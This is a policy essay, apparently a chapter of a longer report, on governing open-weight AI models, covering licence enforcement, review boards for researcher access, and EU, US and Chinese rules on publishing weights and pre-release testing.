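Suing is harder. In December 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, and in May 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described such clauses as untested in court. A developer that sued for breach of contract might have trouble proving that it lost money from the misuse of a model it gave away. A court could order a company to stop using the model, but that wouldn't retrieve copies the company had already shared. BLOOM's licence adds a complication because it describes its copyright permission as "irrevocable", though subject to the licence's terms, and has no clause that ends the permission after a breach.

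Public authorities can act against misuse more directly, without relying on a licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Many such models have licences that forbid this, but the city relied on California's law against unfair business practices, which applies whether or not the operators accepted a licence. Henderson and Lemley think that legislators should generally decide which uses of AI to forbid, and that developers and governments shouldn't depend much on private terms.

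### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known reported breach was of Meta's use policy, which forbids military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT by fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to answer military questions.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It also said that a single outdated model mattered little given how much China was investing in AI. Days later, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for national security work, making an exception to its ban.

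Özcan and colleagues cite the case as evidence that licences are hard to enforce. Meta couldn't recall the model, and a US judgment would have had little effect on a Chinese military institute. The Chinese researchers may never have accepted Meta's terms, since the files leaked in 2023 included a 13-billion-weight model that they could have used instead. The breach came to light because they published a paper on their work, which a more secretive user wouldn't have done.

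The case is weaker evidence that the release caused harm, because the reports described what the tool was for but didn't show that it gave the army an ability it would otherwise have lacked. The choice of licence also mattered less than it might seem, since military use isn't on BLOOM's list of thirteen forbidden uses.

### How often do terms disappear?

Many people who build on a model don't pass its licence terms on, so deliberate violation is only part of the problem. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub. Only 0.4% of the links from a model with an AI-specific licence led to a project with the same kind of licence. Most of the projects had permissive licences instead.

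About 35.5% of the links between models and projects appeared to break the model's terms. Of these 128,568 apparent violations, 85% involved replacing an AI-specific licence with a permissive one. Most looked like mistakes rather than unavoidable conflicts, since choosing a different licence for the project would have fixed 86.4% of them.

These figures probably overstate how often people break the rules. A standard set of compatibility rules from the European Commission flagged only 3.2% of the same links. Jewitt and colleagues rightly say those rules miss the restrictions in AI licences, but their own method looked for programs that load a model by name. Such a program may contain no copy of the weights, and its users may download them from the original page with the terms attached, so a permissive licence on the program's code doesn't necessarily mean the programmer tried to relicense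 the model.

Evidence from altered models supports the same conclusion and avoids that difficulty. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) followed families of models on Hugging Face and found that when a licence changed between a model and its descendants, it tended to change from Llama, Gemma or OpenRAIL terms (a family of behavioural-use licences) towards permissive licences or copyleft ones, which require later versions to stay under the same terms. This is a serious weakness for a chain like the one from BLOOM to the clinic, because if one developer fails to pass on the restrictions, everyone further down the chain may be unaware of them.

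### The open-source objection

Open-source advocates object to behavioural-use licences even when people follow them. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software does not allow a licence to restrict use in any field of work, and the free-software movement treats the freedom to run a program for any purpose as basic. A model whose licence bans its use for medical advice meets neither standard, even if it is easy to download.

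Behavioural-use licences also raise practical objections. Each developer can write a slightly different list of restricted uses, so someone who combines several models may have to follow all of them. Some copyleft licences don't allow extra restrictions, which can make it impossible to combine software under those licences with a model under behavioural-use terms. Private organisations also get to decide what counts as acceptable use, often in vague language.

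Supporters of the licences reply that the alternatives are often worse. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argue that a small team without lawyers may otherwise have to choose between publishing a model with no restrictions and not publishing it at all. They also expect legislation to lag behind the technology, and think developers know their own model's weaknesses better than a general law could address them. To reduce confusion, they want standard clauses that developers can choose from, much as artists choose a Creative Commons licence, but they don't propose making them compulsory.

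The other main reply is that a licence can be useful even if criminals ignore it. A bank or a hospital has lawyers who read licences, a reputation to protect and assets to lose in a lawsuit, so it may well avoid a forbidden use even if the developer would probably never sue. Some public bodies also consider licences when they compare models. A French government centre that advises on digital regulation prefers very open models whose licence forbids unethical use, according to McDuff and colleagues' 2025 paper.

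The advocates are right that developers shouldn't call such models open source, but whether the restrictions do any good is a separate question. Licences plausibly deter law-abiding firms from harmful projects, though the argument rests mostly on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurements of harmful projects prevented. The same incentives may also lead a cautious university to abandon a legitimate study.

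Licences do little to prevent the dangers that worry governments most. Someone who uses an open-weight model to hack into a hospital is already committing a serious crime, so breaching the licence adds almost nothing to their risk of punishment. Licences are better suited to uses that are legal but unwise, such as letting an unreliable model make medical decisions.

### Which terms developers choose now

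Behavioural-use licences spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues found them on about 1% of licensed model pages on Hugging Face in September 2022 and on 24% in January 2024. Much of this growth came from image models based on Stable Diffusion, which used such a licence.

By May 2025 the share of behavioural-use licences had fallen to 12.1%, while common open-source licences covered 61.5%. The number of models with behavioural-use terms still rose, from 41,700 to roughly 79,000, but the total grew faster. The drop in share may partly reflect different ways of sorting licences. Jewitt and colleagues, using a broader category of AI-specific licences, counted 19% in April 2025.

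Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had permissive licences, and 21.2% had a use policy mentioned on the model's page or in its licence. Nearly all of those with a use policy were Llama or Gemma models, DeepSeek models under the company's own licence, or models under a Responsible AI Licence like BLOOM's. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500, and most of them had a permissive licence, Apache 2.0.

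Several leading developers have moved away from restrictions. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model in December 2024 but released R1 under the MIT licence a month later. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss in August 2025. The Allen Institute removed use restrictions from its Dolma training data, which let it release its OLMo models under Apache 2.0. But Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and then back, and Meta still writes its own terms, as it did for Muse Spark Open.

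## Should a community board review releases?

BigScience wrote its own list of forbidden uses for BLOOM, Meta chose which researchers got OPT-175B, and Z.ai decided when to publish GLM-5.3. Liang and colleagues thought that no developer should make such decisions alone. In May 2022 they proposed a review board, with members from universities, companies and civil society, to advise on researchers' requests for access.

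### The case against deciding alone

One developer's mistake can hurt people who had no part in the decision. The number of developers adds to the danger, even if each of them is careful. Suppose ten developers could build the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic member of a group in effect decides for everyone. Real developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their mistakes probably aren't independent. That brings the figure below 40%, but it also means they may all overlook the same danger, which is a reason to consult people outside the industry.

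Liang and colleagues also thought that developers were wasting effort. In 2022 nobody knew how severe the risks were, and a developer working alone might rediscover a harm that another had already found, with the public suffering for it. Competition made this worse, because a company that spends six months on safety work pays for all of it and may lose customers to a faster rival. Each company therefore has a reason to do too little, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did more.

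Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, had already described how this might go wrong. In one scenario from its *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, a developer delays a release to work on protections, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without them. In another, a team withholds its training data on safety grounds, and a conference rejects its paper because the conference requires authors to publish their data. A company might also present a restrictive policy as responsible when it really wants to protect its intellectual property. Shared norms would give the conference grounds for an exception and give outsiders a standard for judging the company's explanation. They would restrain the competitor only if it cared about its reputation.

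### One application, from call to decision

Suppose a privacy researcher at a university wants to know how many people's home addresses a company's closed language model has memorised. Under the proposal, her application would go through five steps.

The company first publishes a call for proposals that describes the model and lists the research it considers most urgent, which in this case includes privacy.

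The researcher then submits a two- or three-page proposal asking for the weights. She explains what she wants to find out, why it matters and how much computing power she needs. Early results from a smaller model strengthen an application, so she reports that one with open weights correctly completed 40 of 10,000 test addresses. In her ethics statement she acknowledges that the study could expose real people. She promises to publish only totals, keep the addresses encrypted, and warn the company before she describes any method of extracting them. She has sent the same proposal to another developer, so she includes a link that lets the two sets of reviewers coordinate.

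The board's chairs assign the proposal to at least three members, one of whom represents the company. In this case, the others are a machine-learning professor and a lawyer from a privacy charity. They assess the study's scientific merit, importance and ethics statement, and can question the researcher during the review. The professor asks why she needs the weights, since an API that returned the probability of chosen words would be enough to measure memorisation. She replies that she also wants to test whether changing the model's activations can stop it from reciting an address. They agree to split the project. She will use a research API now, and if she finds a problem, she can apply to study the activations in a hosted environment.

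The chairs summarise the reviews and recommend approval. The company makes the final decision to approve, reject or defer the project. If it goes against the board's advice, the wider research community can see this. If it approves the project, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The board judges each case separately, deciding whether a particular researcher should have a certain kind of access to a given model now. It doesn't have to decide whether sharing weights is safe in general. Later applicants can cite earlier decisions, and Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from them, much as court rulings build up into law. They saw this as democratic in the sense of collective decision-making.

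However, the proposed board would have a narrower role than the argument for it implies, because it would review requests from researchers. A developer that publishes weights for everyone to download receives no such requests, so the board could influence the decision to publish only indirectly, through whatever norms it had established.

### The bird flu papers

In early March 2019, soon after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner to discuss whether reviewing AI research before publication could work, according to *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley). Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, including that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work and that conferences review risks separately from scientific quality, because the two tasks need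 different expertise. It also encouraged the field to consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises on biological research that someone could misuse.

The NSABB's best-known case shows how hard this work is. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December the NSABB recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. On 30 December the World Health Organization expressed concern that the research could undermine a new international framework for pandemic flu, in a statement listed in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

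The NSABB considered revised versions of both papers in March 2012 and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June. Partnership on AI points out that, because the board changed its mind, nobody learned whether the journals would have followed its original advice.

The original plan also depended on a way to send the missing details to scientists who needed them for vaccines or surveillance, and the US government had no workable system for this. A board for AI models would have an advantage here, because research APIs and hosted environments let a developer share a model without publishing it. But its review might come too late, as the NSABB's did. When the NSABB saw the papers, the altered viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. A board that reviews access to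 a finished model likewise has no say in whether to train it.

At a May 2012 workshop on the controversy, participants discussed requirements that would cover anything from a single funding agency to the whole US government, and review inside each research institution. The legal scholar Lawrence Gostin stressed the international side of the problem, according to the National Academies. Biologists still hadn't settled the matter in 2018, when a journal published a method for making horsepox virus despite microbiologists' concerns that it could help someone recreate smallpox.

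### Stanford's review of research grants

Liang and colleagues had a more encouraging precedent at their own university, Stanford, which set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to look at risks to society as a whole. US universities already had institutional review boards, but these protect people who take part in a study, and federal rules tell them not to consider the long-range effects of applying the study's findings. Much AI research has no human participants, so these boards never review it.

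*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a review for research grants from Stanford's AI institute. Applicants also submit a short statement of their project's risks and how they will reduce them. If the institute wants to fund the project, at least two panel members from different fields read the statement and comment. They approve some projects at once and ask the other teams to revise their plans. The panel can recommend against funding, though it treats this as a last resort. The institute makes the final decision, but it doesn't release any money until the review is complete.

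In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further work on all six of the large grants and on 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, and 23 of the 35 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

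These results are promising but probably overstate the review's benefits. A third of the researchers didn't answer, and a few of those who did had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four researchers could name a concrete change they had made, though one of them had changed the project's main research question. The panel's comments are better evidence because they don't depend on the researchers' opinion of the process. For 26 of the 35 small grants, panel members identified a risk that the applicants hadn't mentioned.

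A review panel can identify a risk without reducing it. One team wanted to build a sensor to detect workers' stress, which an employer could use to spy on staff. After two rounds of discussion, the team promised to explain the design's privacy protections in every paper it published, and the panel accepted this. The promise might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from removing the protections.

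The panel also found that applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely, and responded by asking for specific countermeasures. Partnership on AI had warned that authors would play down risks if reviewers punished them for being frank. Applicants to the board for AI models would face the same temptation, since the board would grade their ethics statements.

By November 2024 the Stanford review had covered more than 160 proposals for over $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The panel had identified bias as a risk in 80% of the AI institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing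 guidance inadequate and came back for more help. This led the Stanford group to start work on a general framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. It is a small example of a norm developing from a single case, as Liang and colleagues hoped.

The Stanford review has leverage over the people it reviews because they can't receive funding until they take part. The proposed board would have similar leverage over researchers, who want access, but none over the developer, which already has the model and could stop posting calls for proposals.

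### What became of the proposal

Liang and colleagues wanted to start small and act quickly, but the board they proposed doesn't seem to have been set up. In December 2023 the Stanford research centre that published the proposal appointed a different board, announced in Stanford HAI's *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Its five members advise on an index that measures how much companies disclose about their models. They don't review releases or requests for access.

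Partnership on AI instead wrote guidance that developers could apply themselves. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists recommended practices for a model once the developer has chosen one of three categories, from specialised to frontier, and one of four kinds of release, from closed development to open access. For a specialised model with open weights, the minimum includes an ethics review process with rules on when not to release a model. Beyond the minimum, it recommends testing whether additional fine-tuning can defeat the model's safeguards.

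The guidance shows that developers can share norms without setting up a board, and a small company could start using it right away. But each developer chooses its own category and checks its own work, so the guidance does little to stop one optimistic developer from deciding for everyone.

In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, July 2024), 18 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society reported that a fairly small number of companies had made most release decisions, largely in private. They agreed that such decisions should at least be consistent, transparent and not arbitrary, and should take society's interests into account, but they left open who should take part. Liang and colleagues had proposed an answer two years earlier.

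A month later, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, recommended that an independent body select researchers and described the 2022 board as one possible design. They examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that the companies still controlled access and could favour research that suited their priorities or posed less commercial threat. OpenAI's programme of free API credits took four to six weeks to consider an application and did not reply to unsuccessful applicants.

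Companies were still choosing who got access in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each picked their own embedded evaluators. Neither has announced a shared outside board to consider applications. If a board like the one proposed in 2022 is operating, it has had no visible part in the year's main decisions about access.

Government institutes and embedded evaluators do some of the work a community board would do, but neither gives an unknown researcher somewhere to apply for access or get a second opinion after a refusal.

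The proposal probably stalled because developers had little reason to adopt it. They would have had to explain their refusals in public, and would mainly have gained advice they could get privately. Researchers also had less need for a board after 2023 because they could download increasingly capable models without asking permission.

### Advice that a developer can ignore

If the company in the invented example were facing a lawsuit over personal data, it would have good reason to reject the privacy study, and the board couldn't overrule it. Liang and colleagues reply that the refusal would be public, and that discussion with the other reviewers would sometimes change a developer's mind.

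Publicity can work only if companies care about criticism and disclose enough for critics to use. But *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a December 2025 article by Bommasani, Liang and two colleagues, covers a study that found the industry was withholding key information (listed in Stanford HAI, *All Work Published on Foundation Models*).

A board could get more influence if someone who controls a resource that developers want made access to it depend on review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could copy the Stanford arrangement internally, for example by requiring a completed review before creating new staff positions. A government that gives developers computing power or contracts could require them to take part in the board's process. The developer would have to go through the review but could still make the final decision about release, as Stanford's institute did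 about its grants.

Harrington and Vermeulen think a legal duty may be necessary, partly because AISI had trouble getting access to models before release despite companies' voluntary commitments. Their example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms. A platform can object only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would create serious problems for security or confidentiality. Under a similar rule, the company with the lawsuit would have to grant the privacy researcher access unless it could show that doing so would create such problems.

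### Delay and the shortage of reviewers

Review takes time. About six months passed between the NSABB's first recommendation and the publication of the second bird flu paper. That is about twice the 93-day lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones in December 2026. A board that worked at that pace would often approve access to a model after researchers could already download one nearly as good.

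Most applications shouldn't take that long. Partnership on AI suggests a quick way to identify low-risk work and let it through, and Stanford's panel passed 25 of 35 small grants without asking for changes. A board that answered within six weeks would be about as fast as OpenAI's programme in 2024. Harrington and Vermeulen also want some researchers to have continuing access, so that someone who monitors a model for bias doesn't have to apply again for each new test.

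The number of reviewers is a harder limit. Meta received more than 4,500 requests for OPT-175B in about twelve weeks, while the Stanford review handled about 160 proposals in its first five years. With three reviewers for each request, a board would have needed more than 13,500 reviews. If Meta wrote a third of them and the rest took an hour each, the outside members would have spent about 9,000 hours on one model, or roughly a year's work for five people.

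Requiring a proposal would deter some applicants, but probably not enough. In 2021, Partnership on AI described peer review in AI as already overstretched, because researchers gain more from writing papers than from reviewing them. It suggested a shared database of experts, but noted that people from outside universities might not be able to work unpaid. Stanford HAI found that ethics review needs extra time and expertise, and advised the US National Science Foundation to add one or two suitable people to its existing panels instead of creating a separate process.

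If many researchers apply for access, it would be more practical to let trusted organisations approve them, as Longpre and colleagues suggested for their safe harbour. Each organisation would get its own key to the developer's API and take responsibility for any misuse. The board could then spend its time on requests for weights or activations, where a mistake would do more harm.

### Members with something to gain

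Under the 2022 design, the developer reviews each proposal and then decides whether to accept the board's advice. The developer could use its review to argue against a study that might embarrass it. Other members may have conflicts too. Partnership on AI notes that AI academics often work for a university and a technology company at the same time. A professor might see a rival's unpublished idea, and an employee of a competing developer might learn about flaws in another company's model.

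Liang and colleagues deliberately accepted some conflicts of interest on the board. They thought the public would rightly distrust a board run mainly by developers, but that a board without developers might achieve little and lose touch with how the technology works. Members could declare their interests and stay out of cases that affect them. Partnership on AI proposed strict confidentiality agreements for a similar pool of experts, to reassure companies that advisers wouldn't pass their secrets to competitors.

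The board could also have three outside members write the reviews, while the company explains the technical risks and answers questions. The company would still make the final decision, but readers could tell the board's independent opinion apart from the company's. The outside members would have more work, so the board would need to pay them. If developers supplied the money, they should pay into a common fund, so that no company could punish the board for an unwelcome recommendation by withdrawing its share.

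### Developers who stay outside

A board that developers join voluntarily has no power over those that don't join. If nine of the ten developers in the earlier example always followed good advice, the tenth could still publish the dangerous model. A board with mostly American members would probably have had little influence over Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3. The NSABB, an American body, had the same weakness because one of the bird flu teams worked in the Netherlands.

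Norms can still affect a developer that hasn't joined. Conferences can ask its staff how they assessed the risks, hosting sites can refuse its files, and large customers can ask whether anyone outside the company reviewed the release. These pressures work best on developers that want a good reputation with those groups. They would hardly affect a company that saw an advantage in releasing what its rivals had held back.

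This objection matters much less for the board's main task of helping researchers study closed models. The privacy researcher needs to know what one company's model has memorised. Models vary a good deal in how much they memorise, so another developer's published weights don't answer her question. A board could therefore be useful to her even if only two or three developers joined. Preventing a determined developer from publishing dangerous weights would take a requirement it couldn't decline, such as mandatory testing by the state.

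## What do governments require before weights are published?

Neither the European Union nor the US federal government requires developers to get permission before they publish a model's weights. The EU requires developers of the largest models to test them. The United States invites companies to submit their most capable closed models for testing, but not open-weight models. China's main rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public rather than weights, though the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing them.

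### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and to give other companies information about it. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and details of the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary.

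The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define "open-source" fairly strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with very many users. Neither OPT-175B's licence nor Llama 2's would have qualified. A developer that releases a model only for research, to reduce risk, can therefore end up with more paperwork than one that releases it to everybody.

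The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used at each step × tokens of training text

Training a university model with 32 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 12% of the threshold. A model that uses 42 billion weights at each step, as Muse Spark Open does, would reach the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no such risk.

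Above the threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same duties. The developer has to notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It doesn't need the Commission to approve the results before publishing.

The main change in 2026 came on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't remove copies already downloaded. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amendments, mainly to delay the rules on high-risk uses of AI, that would have left the open-source exemption unchanged.

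### Research under the AI Act

The Act doesn't cover models developed solely for scientific research, nor does it cover research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A university that trains and uses a model only to study memorisation is outside the Act. Its position is less clear if it then publishes the weights and businesses start using them.

A company that lends the weights of a commercial model to ten laboratories can't easily rely on the exclusion for research models, because it built the model to sell. It might rely on the other exclusion if the model isn't on sale yet. The Act doesn't settle whether lending weights to a few chosen researchers counts as putting the model on the market.

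Under the Commission's guidelines, researchers who fine-tune somebody else's model normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most academic projects use a tiny fraction of that.

### American policy before the summer of 2026

In July 2024, the US Commerce Department reported that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly. It left the choice of how to release a model to its developer and proposed giving academics better access to computing power.

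The US government became more cautious after Claude Mythos Preview. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that a draft had proposed 90 days and that the final version contains no new duties for universities.

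The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out its use as a basis for compulsory licensing. The White House gave companies the details in August but didn't publish them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models and expressly places no restrictions on open ones after release. American open-weight models might still face review later if their capabilities improve sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

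This is an odd result, because closed models are the only ones a developer can withdraw after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

Some states have their own rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers don't need approval to deploy such a model, but they must publish a report when they do, and the largest must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, which makes the law unusually clear about outside researchers.

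### The attempt to ban Chinese open-weight models

Officials considered restricting Chinese models in 2025. One proposal would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who opposed regulation stopped these efforts, but some of them later left, and support for a ban grew again in the summer of 2026 as Chinese models improved, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

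By June a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans generally need a licence to supply. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Senior officials then debated sanctions and trade bans aimed at open-weight models, but backed away after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Those objections included the July open letter, which OpenAI and Google signed after publication. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, counted Anthropic as the only major American developer that still had not signed.

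Supporters of a ban have not secured one, and the government had taken no action to restrict Chinese AI companies by 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials were discussing a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers to protect access to open weights on 2 December.

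Congress may restrict which models the government itself uses. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals that were pending in October. A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them, with an exception for security research. A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department and extend it to "derivative models", including fine-tuned or compressed versions. Neither would stop a university from downloading Qwen to study it, but a laboratory that fine-tuned Qwen for a defence project might have to start again with another model.

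### On what authority did the government stop Fable 5?

The June order against Anthropic shows that the US government can halt a release in practice, though it is much less certain that the government had the legal power to do so.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce often sends these letters to chip suppliers about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered foreign nationals of every country.

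Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds for the department's order. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it a weak basis for an order that also excluded Canadians.

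Whether Anthropic was exporting anything is also in some doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer abroad sends text to the model and gets text back without seeing the weights. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on Fable 5's answers and so copy some of its abilities. But the export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a compiled program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the program.

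Weights are different because whoever receives them has the working model. According to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign national access to weights probably does count as releasing technology. The Commerce Department would therefore have a better argument against a developer about to send weights abroad than it had against Anthropic. It would still face difficulties because the export rules largely exempt software that is already public. A January 2025 rule would have added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list and exempted published weights, but the department abandoned it that May.

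The order didn't last long enough to settle these questions. On 26 June Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued a week earlier. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

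Even so, the order seems to have changed how companies behave. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group, and it opened the model to everyone only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. That fairly describes the position of a large American company with a leading closed model. It fits open-weight developers much less well, because the framework leaves them out and many of the leading ones are Chinese.

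### China's support for openness and control

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Chinese officials haven't yet decided how to balance development and security for open weights, though they routinely insist on both. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and openness, then said that AI must remain secure and controllable, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks some observers misread the speech as a promise that Chinese companies could go on publishing weights whatever the risk.

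China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in China. A company that launches a chatbot there may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules don't set up an approval process for publishing weights, and they exempt research institutions that don't offer a service to the public. But Webster has no doubt that the government could stop a release, through legal or other means, so officials must have found the release of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, or at least not bad enough to prevent.

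Webster gives several reasons why Chinese officials might allow open models. These models spread Chinese technology abroad and put pressure on expensive American competitors. They also help companies that don't have enough chips to serve all their users themselves. He doubts that officials worry about dissidents using downloaded models, because anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China still has to use platforms that the state monitors.

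Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a policy change. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, three months after he wrote, so the stronger hacking abilities of this autumn's models had not changed the policy by then.

### Sharing weights with researchers only

A developer that wants to repeat what Meta did with OPT-175B will find few rules written for the purpose.

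| | Publishing weights for everyone | Giving weights only to chosen researchers | How the state could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No approval; testing duties above the systemic-risk threshold | No special procedure; a research-only licence loses the open-source exemption | The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model |
| United States | No federal approval or testing duty; California requires reports on the largest models | No general approval, but Commerce could demand an export licence | A letter to the company, on disputed authority |
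| China | No approval process in the 2023 rules | The 2023 rules exempt research institutions that don't serve the public | Formal or informal pressure on the company |

American export law could make careful sharing harder than open publication. Suppose a company gives a university the weights of a closed model, and one of the doctoral students is an Indian citizen. If the Commerce Department has made those weights subject to a licence, letting the student work on them may count as an export to India. If the company had published the weights, the exemption for published software would probably apply. The problem is hypothetical because the department currently has no general licence requirement for weights, but a university that accepts restricted weights would be wise to ask whether a licence is needed.

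None of the three legal systems gives outside researchers a general right to a model's weights, sets a standard for how securely a university must store them, or makes clear who is responsible if a recipient leaks a copy. The EU's duty to protect systemic-risk models against theft could count against a developer that gives copies to hundreds of laboratories, though it was presumably not aimed at research.

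### Should governments require testing before release?

The best argument for compulsory testing is that tests after publication come too late to change the decision to publish. AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came 34 days after Moonshot published the weights. If Moonshot had been required to get an outside test first, it would have had such results while it could still offer the model through an API instead or make further cuts.

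A test costs about the same for any developer, so it burdens small developers more. Suppose a thorough worst-case fine-tuning test costs $500,000. That would add 0.1% to the costs of a company that spent $500 million on a model, but 10% to those of a university that spent $5 million. The burden on research could be far worse if the law required a test for each set of weights. *AuditBench* published 56 altered versions of one model, and testing them separately at that price would cost $28 million, which no university would spend on such a study.

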